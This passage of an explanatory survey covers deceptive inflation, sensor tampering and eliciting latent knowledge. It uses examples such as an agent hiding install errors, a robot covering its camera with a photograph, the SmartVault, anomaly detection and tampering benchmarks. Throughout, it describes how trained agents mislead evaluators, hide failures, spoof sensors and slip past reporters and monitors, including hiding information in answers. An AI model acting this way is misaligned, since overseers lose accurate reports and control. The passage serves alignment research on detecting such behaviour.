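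The software installer mentioned earlier shows how this happens. The agent first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, but a hidden failure carries an extra penalty r. Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

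A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a return of −5. If the person considers these equally likely, they value the log at −2, the average. They value an open failure at its true return of −4, so hiding a failure raises the apparent return by 2.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True expected return | How good it looks to the person |
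|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on these judgements hides its errors. Each hidden failure appears better than it is by 3, and failures happen half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 if the agent logged its errors.

A more suspicious person would remove this incentive. Hiding errors looks worse than logging them once the person believes the probability of a hidden failure exceeds 5/(5 + r), here about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained agents at a range of penalties and beliefs, and the agents switched from hiding to logging exactly at this threshold.

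But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. Trying is then worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A person who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. The agent then attempts the installation with logging on, because this person rates a visible error above a short log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. They show that if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads the agent to the best plan.

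### Why a better appearance requires an error

Theorem 4.5 generalizes these examples. If a policy π_obs is best by appearance, a policy π* is best by true return, and neither is best by both, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the expected G_obs minus the expected G. Subtracting this equation for π* from the one for π_obs gives

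(increase in overestimation) + (decrease in underestimation) = (gain in appearance) + (loss in true return).

Both terms on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be positive too. For the installer, hiding errors raises the apparent return by 1 and lowers the true return by 0.5, and the total of 1.5 is all overestimation.

The theorem assumes that each state has a fixed observation, that the person chooses according to the formula above, and that comparisons are unlimited. It also assumes that the learner ignores the person's limited view and that training finds the policy with the highest G_obs. It describes what happens if the best-looking policy differs from the best one, but not how often they differ. For example, with the more suspicious person and a 50% chance of success, logging errors is both the best-looking policy and the best one.

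The errors also depend on what the person knows about the agent. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how the policy behaves would value it correctly on average, even without observing anything, though they consider this case unrealistic. A reward head trained once falls far short of such a judge. A person is right to trust an image of a parcel on the shelf while the parcel robot has no history of covering its lens. But a head trained on that person's labels will still score the image highly after the robot has learned to cover its lens with the photograph.

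Changing the person's answers does not always help. In another example from Lang and colleagues, two outcomes look identical, and the action that leads to the better one sometimes fails visibly. The person can rank the shared appearance above or below the visible failure, but neither ranking leads the agent to take the best action.

### Modelling what the person believes

A learner could interpret feedback more accurately if it had an accurate model of the person's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the simulated robot hand from 2017. If the model includes the judges' belief that the hand was holding the ball, the learner can attribute their approval to holding the ball instead of to what the hand actually did.

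This doesn't always determine the right reward. Suppose a person sees an image of a parcel on the shelf and believes with 90% probability that the parcel is there and with 10% probability that a photograph covers the lens. The person gives a parcel on the floor in plain view a reward of 0. Even if the learner knows these probabilities, the feedback determines only the average

0.9 × (reward for the parcel) + 0.1 × (reward for the photograph) = 0.9.

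Very different reward functions satisfy this equation.

| Reward function | Parcel on the shelf | Photograph over the lens | Average under the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's actual values | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal reward for equal appearance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reversed | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

All three predict the same choices, so more comparisons of the same images can't distinguish them. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 rules out the last row, but the photograph could still have any reward in that range, including one slightly higher than the parcel's.

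Theorem 5.2 states this problem in general form. A return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true G exactly when G̃ = G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is a return function that the environment allows and whose average under the person's belief is 0 for every possible set of observations. In the reversed row, G′ is −1 for the parcel and +9 for the photograph, so its average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. In an example with three outcomes, two of which look alike, they show that a reward function can fit all the feedback and still rank the worst outcome highest.

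When an agent installs CUDA successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The person can't distinguish the two cases from the log, so their feedback determines only the average reward across them. That feedback is consistent with a very large reward for succeeding with error messages off. An agent trained on that reward would hide its errors, even though the learner had modelled the person correctly.

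### When the feedback is enough

In another of the paper's examples, the feedback determines the return completely. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent installed NumPy quietly or skipped it. Feedback on this log determines only an average of the values of quiet installation and skipping. But other sequences produce logs with only one possible explanation, and comparisons between those logs determine the value of skipping. The learner can then calculate the value of a quiet installation from the average.

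Lang and colleagues tested both installers with a simulated person and a learner that was given the person's exact beliefs. They fitted a reward function to the person's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences, then calculated the best policy for it. The penalty for a hidden failure or an unwanted long log was 1.

| Task and chance of success | Person's belief about a short log | Standard method | Method that models the belief |
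|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs NumPy with a long log | Installs NumPy quietly |

The standard method never found the best policy, while the method that models the belief found it in three of four cases. One of those three was luck, according to the paper, because some ambiguity remains in both rows for CUDA. The experiment supports the theory but provides little evidence about real reviewers, whose beliefs nobody knows exactly and whose logs can run to thousands of lines.

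Time can also distinguish two states that look identical. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, two such states tend to last for different lengths of time before the person sees something else. The parcel robot would be in this situation if its photograph were badly taped. Suppose a person judges the last frame of each clip and is 50% sure of a real delivery after a short clip and 90% sure after a long one, because a photograph would probably have fallen by then. With a as the reward for the parcel and b as the reward for the photograph, the feedback gives

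0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. Lang and colleagues also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small it must be depends on how much the person's beliefs differ between observations. If the person were 50% sure after a short clip and 55% sure after a long one, but the learner assumed 49% for the long clip, it would infer −2 for the parcel and 3 for the photograph, so an error of six percentage points would reverse the ranking.

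### Beliefs about features

People rarely assign probabilities to entire sequences of states, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly it seems to be present. The return is a weighted sum of the features that are actually present, and the person's feedback applies the same weights to the features they believe are present.

In their example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. None of the ratings reflects the reviewer's view of security flaws, so a learner could even infer a reward for introducing them. If the reviewer also rates a fifth piece of code and notices a flaw in it, that rating removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses the first flaw. In general, the feedback is sufficient if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of feature lists that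 the person has believed at some point.

For the parcel robot, one clip in which the person sees the print go over the lens could be enough to determine how bad a covered lens is, even in clips where the person doesn't notice it. This requires much less than a judge who is never fooled. But to use that information, the learner has to recognize a covered lens when the person can't, and know what the person believed in each clip.

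Lang and Forré suggest building both parts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network whose internal representations might include the features people care about. They offer this as a preliminary proposal and don't test it. Without something like it, designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this unworkable for open-ended tasks.

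### Two explanations of the same rewards

All these methods assume that the labels are about something in the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't learn this from the rewards alone. If people send a reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

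In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

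The agent could test its hypotheses about the box and the camera by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the hypothesis about the box. No experiment can refute the hypothesis about the camera this way, because every reward comes through the camera.

The same test can happen by accident if a parcel robot's reward head keeps training on labels from its camera. The first time a photograph of a parcel on the shelf slips over the lens, the label is 1 while the real parcel is on the floor. This is evidence against "the reward is 1 when the parcel is on the shelf" and for "the reward is 1 when the camera shows a parcel on the shelf". If the labels come from the clerk, the same accident gives a label of 0, which refutes the camera hypothesis. But no label from the clerk can refute the hypothesis that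 the reward is whatever the clerk records.

Cohen and colleagues are therefore right that data can't eliminate every hypothesis about the signal, but it can eliminate particular ones. Which remaining hypothesis a head learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule its design and training favour when several fit the data. Cohen's argument assumes that the agent doesn't find the hypothesis about the world far more plausible from the start. He expects this assumption to fail for a chess program, because a rule that rewards winning at chess is much simpler than one that involves the Earth and a computer running a chess game. But an agent that already models cameras and computers for its work can represent the rule about the signal with little extra complexity.

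A reward head on a Dreamer-type latent state may even respond more to how the image looks than to where the parcel is. The reconstruction loss trains the state to encode the image, so the state should show clearly whether the image has a parcel on the shelf. The parcel's actual position may be harder to recover, or missing. This is an inference from how the model trains, not a measured result.

### Labelled counterexamples

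The hosts of Hear This Idea suggest to Cohen covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message must also reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The hypothesis about the camera can then become "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which still fits all the data.

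He grants that this makes the camera hypothesis more complicated and leaves the box hypothesis unchanged. Enough such measures might bias the agent so strongly towards the box that it never considers the camera. He would like researchers to find out whether this approach is reasonable.

Suppose a learner halves the weight of a rule for every extra bit needed to write it down, and the rule about the parcel is 20 bits longer than the rule about the camera. The camera rule starts about a million times more likely. If each type of labelled spoof adds a separate 5-bit exception to the camera rule, the two rules are equally likely after four types, and the parcel rule is about a million times more likely after eight. But if one exception, such as "unless the clerk records a failure", covers every type, further types don't change the odds.

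A reward head can use that exception only if it can predict from its input what the clerk will record. In the parcel robot's latent state, the available clue may be that a print covers the lens. A head that has learned "the image shows a parcel on the shelf and no print covers the lens" gives the photograph a low score, which stops that trick. It still gives the full score to a dummy box, or to a mirror that makes a parcel elsewhere appear to be on the shelf.

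Labelled spoofs of many different types would make such a list of exceptions longer, and a rule about the parcel's position simpler by comparison. These spoofs help only if the latent state contains that position and the clerk's labels are right. If the clerk also mistakes certain dummies for parcels, a rule that predicts the clerk's judgement fits the labels better than a rule about the parcel. In the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, a model that answers by predicting a person's judgement is called a human simulator.

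## Eliciting latent knowledge and the reward head

A reward head can read a latent state that records the covered lens and still score the photograph as a success, because it may have learned to predict how a person would judge the image. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this problem, usually called ELK, with an imaginary agent built much like the parcel robot. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was looking for training methods that would work no matter how a model represents the world.

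### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI system operates it. A learned predictor takes in the camera images so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the system takes those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search then compares many series of actions and picks the one whose predicted video gets the best score from the second model.

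| Part of the SmartVault | Counterpart in the parcel robot | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | World model | Past images and proposed actions | Predicted video |
| Model of human judgement | Reward head that reads images | Predicted video | Score |
| Search | Planner | Scores of many plans | Chosen actions |
| Reporter (proposed addition) | Reward head that reads a latent state | Predictor's internal state | Answer to a question |

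The system scores every plan with its current evaluator, so rewriting the evaluator doesn't raise a plan's score. But the evaluator's only input is the predicted video, so a plan that lets the thief take the diamond and leave a perfect picture of it in front of the camera gets the same score as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

More cameras would make spoofing harder, and so would a guard who visits the vault and writes a report. Christiano and colleagues support such measures but don't want to depend on them, since a sufficiently capable system might overpower the guard and write the report itself.

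"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter to a predictor. In its simple picture, the predictor first infers what is happening and then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output head that shares the first stage and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. In a more detailed version, the predictor is a variational autoencoder, which has much the same parts as a Dreamer model. The reporter reads its latent state z and learns from states that the model inferred with the help of the later images.

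A Dreamer reward head therefore already has the structure of a reporter, though it answers only one question and its answer is a number. Adding a reporter to such an agent would require no new kind of network. The hard part is training the head to give the right answer.

### What the predictor knows

Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. A predictor that correctly forecasts both the intact picture and the rip must have used internal state that depends on the screen. Christiano and colleagues say such a predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they want the reporter to pass this knowledge on.

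*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of knowledge, but it lists some signs of it. The fact in question should be concrete and have observable effects. The predictor's computation should contain a feature that reliably correlates with the fact, and this correlation should help explain why the predictor's loss is low. The weakly taped photograph from the earlier example passes this test, because a model that tracks the weak tape can predict that the photograph will fall.

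The glued photograph is a harder case. The model must somehow use the lens-covering command to predict the image of a full shelf right after it, but its state may not retain information about the cover afterwards. A reporter might therefore find evidence in the state at the moment of covering that is gone fifty steps later. ELK deals with cases where the state still contains the evidence.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

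People can label the reporter's training data reliably only when they understand what happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with recordings in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They then ask what the reporter will answer when a stronger system finds a trick that people can't see.

Their main test case assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables with arrows between them, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. A small net for the parcel robot's predictor could look like this:

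action → parcel's position → image

action → cover on the lens → image

The person's net also contains the parcel, the cover and the image, but the person can't follow motor commands and so learns nothing from the action. Suppose they start with rough expectations: an 80% chance that the parcel is on the shelf, a 19% chance that it is on the floor in plain view, and a 1% chance that it is on the floor and a photograph covers the lens. They also expect nine out of ten photographs to show an edge. When they see the parcel on the shelf and no edge, Bayes' rule gives

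P(parcel on shelf | image) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999,

so they answer yes. If they see an edge, they answer no, because only a photograph has one.

A reporter could learn either of two ways to answer. The direct translator reads the parcel's position from the predictor's network and reports it. The human simulator reads only the image from the network, works out what the person would conclude from it, and reports that conclusion.

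| Case | Parcel's position in the predictor's net | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 deliveries in training | Shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,900 plain failures in training | Floor | No | No | No |
| 100 photographs with an edge in training | Floor | No | No | No |
| Perfect photograph after training | Floor | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match all 10,000 training labels, so both have zero loss, and more data of the same three kinds would not separate them. They differ only on the perfect photograph. If training has produced the human simulator, the planner gets a full score for covering the lens, just as it would from a head that reads the image, even though the latent state records that the parcel is on the floor.

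### Which errors in the labels matter

The direct translator and the human simulator stop fitting the labels equally well once a spoofed observation fools the person labelling the data. Suppose the training data includes five perfect photographs and the person labels them all as successes. The direct translator disagrees with those five labels, while the human simulator matches every label because it makes the same mistakes as the person, so training favours the human simulator.

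The harmful errors are systematic ones that a model of the person could reproduce, such as being fooled by a good photograph. If the person instead presses the wrong key at random on five ordinary deliveries, neither reporter can predict the mistakes, and both incur the same loss.

Correct labels for cases that fool the viewer penalize a reporter that simulates the viewer, at least at first. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and label the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known weaknesses in the camera software and the viewers don't think of that one, a reporter that simulates the viewers will give wrong answers. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, will match every label and still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

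Some errors are tolerable if training favours the direct translator for another reason. Suppose training minimizes

(error rate) + λ × (penalty),

where the penalty measures some undesirable property of the reporter, such as its size, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If systematic mistakes by the labeller are the only source of error, the direct translator wins when their rate is below λ × (the simulator's penalty − the translator's penalty). If that product is 0.001, training can tolerate up to ten such mistakes in 10,000 labels. If the simulator has the smaller penalty, even perfect labels will lead to the simulator.

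Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about keeping errors rare. For example, training could penalize only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and another AI could point out how the person might be mistaken. They think it is harder to find a penalty that favours the direct translator.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

To find such a penalty, they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

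One proposal is to penalize complexity, which many training methods already do in some form. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a mapping between the person's concepts and the predictor's variables. The breaker replies that this mapping can be larger than the person's model. If the predictor represents the stockroom as individual atoms, "parcel" corresponds to a very complicated pattern, while the person's model stays the same size.

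Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor models every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The translator must store the full cell pattern of each kind of object, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. People's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator is simpler.

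The builder can penalize computation time instead. The human simulator has to reason through the person's model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, the lookup is slow too. The person's reasoning may also be fairly easy in the cases that training covers.

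This second reply is weaker than the first because Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the human simulator slow enough to lose. They leave this open as a direction for research.

### Penalties on relying on the predicted video

Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. The designers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalize it for all the computation used to produce them. In the case of the ripping screen, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will notice the rip.

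The counterexample is a cautious thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft takes place, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time with the rule "answer yes as soon as it is clear that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is". If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training data, the penalty will favour it, and the reporter will report that the diamond is safe even when the thief is taking it.

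For a Dreamer-type agent, the proposal needs a change to have any effect. The reward head never reads the decoded image, but z describes that image anyway. In Christiano and colleagues' version for a latent state, the reporter receives the random numbers the model used to draw z instead of z itself. It has to recompute whatever it needs from them, so using anything that takes many steps to derive takes more computation.

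### Rewarding answers that vary with the state

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited people to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 proposals, which earned $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions.

One group of proposals started from two situations that produce the same video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The predictor's internal state differs between them, and so do the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator gives the same answer in both. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the internal state changes.

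A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the latent state as a random seed. Suppose the image is blurred and a person would be 70% sure that the parcel is on the shelf. The reporter can take some irrelevant number from the latent state, answer no if its last digit is 0, 1 or 2, and answer yes otherwise. Its answers then vary with the state and match the person's confidence, but they have nothing to do with where the parcel is. A planner could make this worse by looking for plans that happen to produce a favourable digit.

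A stronger version trains a second AI to do something useful with the answers, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and rewards the reporter if this works. Random-looking answers are of little use for this task, but a reporter can encode information in the wording of its answers. If the designers allow only yes or no, it can use answers that nobody can check, such as those about the far side of the moon. Consistency checks make such a code harder to construct, and the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by assuming that an efficient code still exists.

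### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

ARC then concentrated on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tests whether a good-looking prediction arises inside the model in the same way as in cases that people trust. It doesn't train a reporter to answer questions. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about this research, Neyman introduces it with the simulated robot that only seemed to grasp a ball.

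The designers begin with recordings in which the diamond appears to be in the vault because it is there. They look for an explanation of how the model's weights lead it to predict this appearance so often. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. For a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted image. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief chose a good match, so the usual explanation no longer applies.

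This method looks for unusual processing, unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. An odd-looking image can therefore pass, and an ordinary-looking one can fail. The method needs no labelled examples of tampering, and the designers don't have to know what the thief might do.

In practice there will be several normal reasons, and the trusted data may include some tampering. ARC proposes choosing a small ε that is larger than the share of cases due to tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good-looking cases in the trusted data. The designers reject a new plan if any plausibly good set fails to account for the plan's predicted success.

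In an invented example, the trusted recordings all end with an image of a parcel on the shelf, and ε is 1%.

| How the image came about | Share of trusted cases | Verdict on a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lifted the parcel from the floor | 90.0% | Accept |
| Robot slid it across from the next shelf | 9.1% | Accept |
| Robot covered the lens, unnoticed | 0.5% | Reject |
| Robot pushed it up with a pole | 0.4% | Reject |

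Lifting and sliding together account for 99.1% of the cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set doesn't explain the covered lens, so the method rejects it. The method accepts sliding because no set without sliding reaches 99%.

The pole, an honest method, is a false alarm. No value of ε would accept the pole and reject the photograph, because the photograph trick is more common in this data than the pole. With cleaner data, in which only 0.1% of the cases were photographs, an ε of 0.2% would separate the two.

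New but harmless behaviour is a more serious problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the diamond always appeared safe because nobody touched it. When the system later stops a thief, the diamond appears safe for a new reason, and the method may reject the defence along with the tampering. ARC suggests using the agreement between two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the vault is undisturbed or successfully defended, the sensors agree because the diamond is in place. Tampering acts on each sensor separately. An explanation of the agreement that includes the diamond's presence could therefore cover the defence but not the tampering.

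The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether an explanation covers a new case. It identifies the second step as the most likely to fail. Researchers have also tried simpler detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested these on language models and concluded that they may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones.

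### Reasons that no fast test can separate

Two different reasons for the same prediction might also be impossible to tell apart in any reasonable amount of time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this worry with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether n is prime by choosing a random whole number a smaller than n and testing whether

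aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n.

Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each 1 less than a prime factor of 561.

In the analogy, numbers that pass the test correspond to good-looking images, primes to real successes, and Carmichael numbers to spoofs. A search for a number that passes the test and has another property may return a Carmichael number if that property is rare among primes. Similarly, a planner that searches for good-looking images may return a spoof, even though no part of its predictor distinguishes spoofs from successes.

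Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a true example of mechanisms that nobody can distinguish, and the post's author didn't know of one. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they found the better tests, and there is no obvious way to derive a better test from the Fermat test automatically. The author gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

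If no efficient network can compute honest answers, the reporter fails too, even if its loss rewards them. Interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, would face the same obstacle, because understanding the predictor wouldn't reveal whether it had predicted real or spoofed success.

The Alignment Research Center considers this situation very strange, since the system would be tampering with its sensors without in any ordinary sense knowing it. It discusses some possible solutions that don't require telling all mechanisms apart. People could make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the task. Or they could make them robust enough that tampering wouldn't happen by accident, and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt in the part of the system that proposes actions. For the parcel robot, that would mean inspecting how the planner arrived at the plan to cover the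 lens, as well as how the world model predicted its result.

### Obstacles to finding and using explanations

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success. He would give it a much lower chance.

Some facts that a model uses have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if an explanation may treat such regularities as given, it might also treat "this model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, which would leave the behavior that matters unexplained. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two, a search for explanations could also waste effort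 deriving a theory of gravity that the model doesn't have.

Explanations that refer to goals cause a different problem. People explain full shop shelves by saying that competent staff want to keep them full. Similarly, one could explain the parcel robot's camera image by saying that the robot wants the camera to show a parcel on the shelf and is good at making that happen. This is equally true whether the robot carries the parcel to the shelf or covers the lens with a photograph of it, so the photograph would count as a success for the usual reason.

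In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the post that the plan had since become clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything that a network computes and to accept unexplained regularities only in the data that comes from outside. The researcher agreed that a system that builds another AI to do its work can't be sure what that AI will do. The researcher also said that ARC had not yet focused on combining explanations with facts about the outside world, and would first find out whether it could explain networks in purely computational settings, which do not include a stockroom.

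In a companion post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) considers how to use explanations once researchers have them. In the post's example, a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault's AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is hard to see how any method could accept this as the usual reason for the diamond staying there and still reject tampering. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill would set off false alarms, and adds that the dispute is hard to settle because ARC had no working algorithm to test.

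ARC answered that tampering is fragile. Suppose a robot covers two cameras, each with its own photograph of the parcel on the shelf. If the designers use the predictor to see what would happen if the robot took only half of these actions, one camera shows the parcel on the shelf and the other shows it on the floor. Half of an honest delivery may also leave the parcel on the floor, but both cameras will show it there. The designers could therefore detect the tampering from the contradiction between the sensors.

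Matolcsi calls the idea clever but doubts that it is enough:

- Nobody had worked out how to remove parts of a plan in a principled way, or how ARC's explanations would help.
- The number of possible partial plans doubles with every action, so a plan of 40 actions has about a trillion of them. Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- A system could hire people, or build another AI, to tamper with both cameras. Half of that plan may lead to no tampering at all and so to no contradiction.
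- If a thief is attacking the cameras and the system honestly defends both, half of its defence leaves one camera in the thief's hands. The sensors then contradict each other although the system did nothing wrong.

The last case seems less worrying for the parcel robot than for the vault, because nobody else in the stockroom is trying to deceive the robot. The case involving hired help also matters less for a robot that can only move its own arm. For that robot, the fragility test looks more practical than the search for explanations, if the robot has at least two sensors and a world model that predicts partial plans accurately.

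### How much the worst case says about likely systems

ARC rejects a method if it fails in a single imaginable world, so we may learn little from a rejection about the systems people actually build. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of ARC's contest, acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". ARC also says existing models don't pose hard instances of ELK. In small test worlds with a robot, a few cameras and a diamond, it sees very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator, so ordinary training on labelled examples should work.

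Christiano and colleagues defend the strict standard mainly because a method that depends on people understanding an AI's plans may stop working soon after the AI surpasses them, with little warning and little time to find another. Another reason is that they can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to test one. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

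The objection is right that each counterexample to the penalties requires the direct translator to be penalized more heavily than the human simulator, for instance because it is slower or more complex, and shows only that this is possible. In a stockroom with one shelf, a latent state might hold the parcel's position in a form that a small head can decode. A simple penalty could then be enough, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

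The argument about equal losses survives this objection because it doesn't require an exotic predictor. If no training example fools the labeller, a head that predicts the labeller's judgement fits the data as well as one that predicts the actual outcome. Such a head can also be very simple when the question is narrow. To predict whether a person will say that the parcel is on the shelf, it needs little more than whether the image shows the parcel there, which should be easy to read from a Dreamer-type latent state. A small reward head could therefore behave like a human simulator without containing anything like a model of a person.

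Christiano and colleagues are less strict about what they would do if they had to deploy a powerful system soon. They would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, including penalties they had rejected as solutions, and treat a plan as unsafe if any reporter detected tampering. For the parcel robot, this would mean training several reward heads and using the lowest score. If each of five heads had an independent 60% chance of becoming a direct translator, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But heads that share a latent state and a set of labels will tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. For example, if the latent state has lost the parcel's position, all five will fail to detect the photograph.

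## Experiments on telling real success from tampered measurements

A latent state may record that a photograph covers the lens, but the argument about equal losses does not show whether a head trained on trusted labels will use that record. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, ran the first direct tests of this, using language models and text instead of robots and images. On one of their datasets, the best method ranked a real success above a fake one in about 95% of pairs. The method learned from tampering attempts that had partly failed, so its training data must include some.

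### Four datasets of real and fake successes

Each example in the four datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label for the outcome. In the trusted set, the situations are simple and the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted set, something may have interfered with the measurements. An example whose measurements all indicate success is a real positive if the outcome is a success and a fake positive if it is a failure.

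| Dataset | What counts as success | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault after a short Python program has run | Shine, hardness and a text description of the contents | The program swaps the diamond for a hard rock and overwrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records | The AI forges all three |
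| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | Whether the edited text has three features linked to that condition | Edits for other conditions add the same features |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses two equal numbers |

Fake positives make up between 2% and 13% of the training examples. GPT-4 wrote the stories and determined what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. Roger and colleagues made this dataset harder by having some honest AIs earn their profits through hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging words that sound criminal.

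A detector can learn from the texts, the measurements and the knowledge of which cases are trusted, but not from the true labels of untrusted cases. Its score is the AUROC on only those pairs with one real and one fake positive. Roger and colleagues used those hidden labels to calculate this score, to train a comparison probe that serves as a ceiling, and to decide which techniques to feature in the paper. Choosing techniques this way may slightly inflate the results.

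### One vault program

In one of the paper's example programs, a "protector" acts first and a "robber" second.

| Step | Contents of the vault afterwards |
|---|---|
| The program creates the vault | Diamond |
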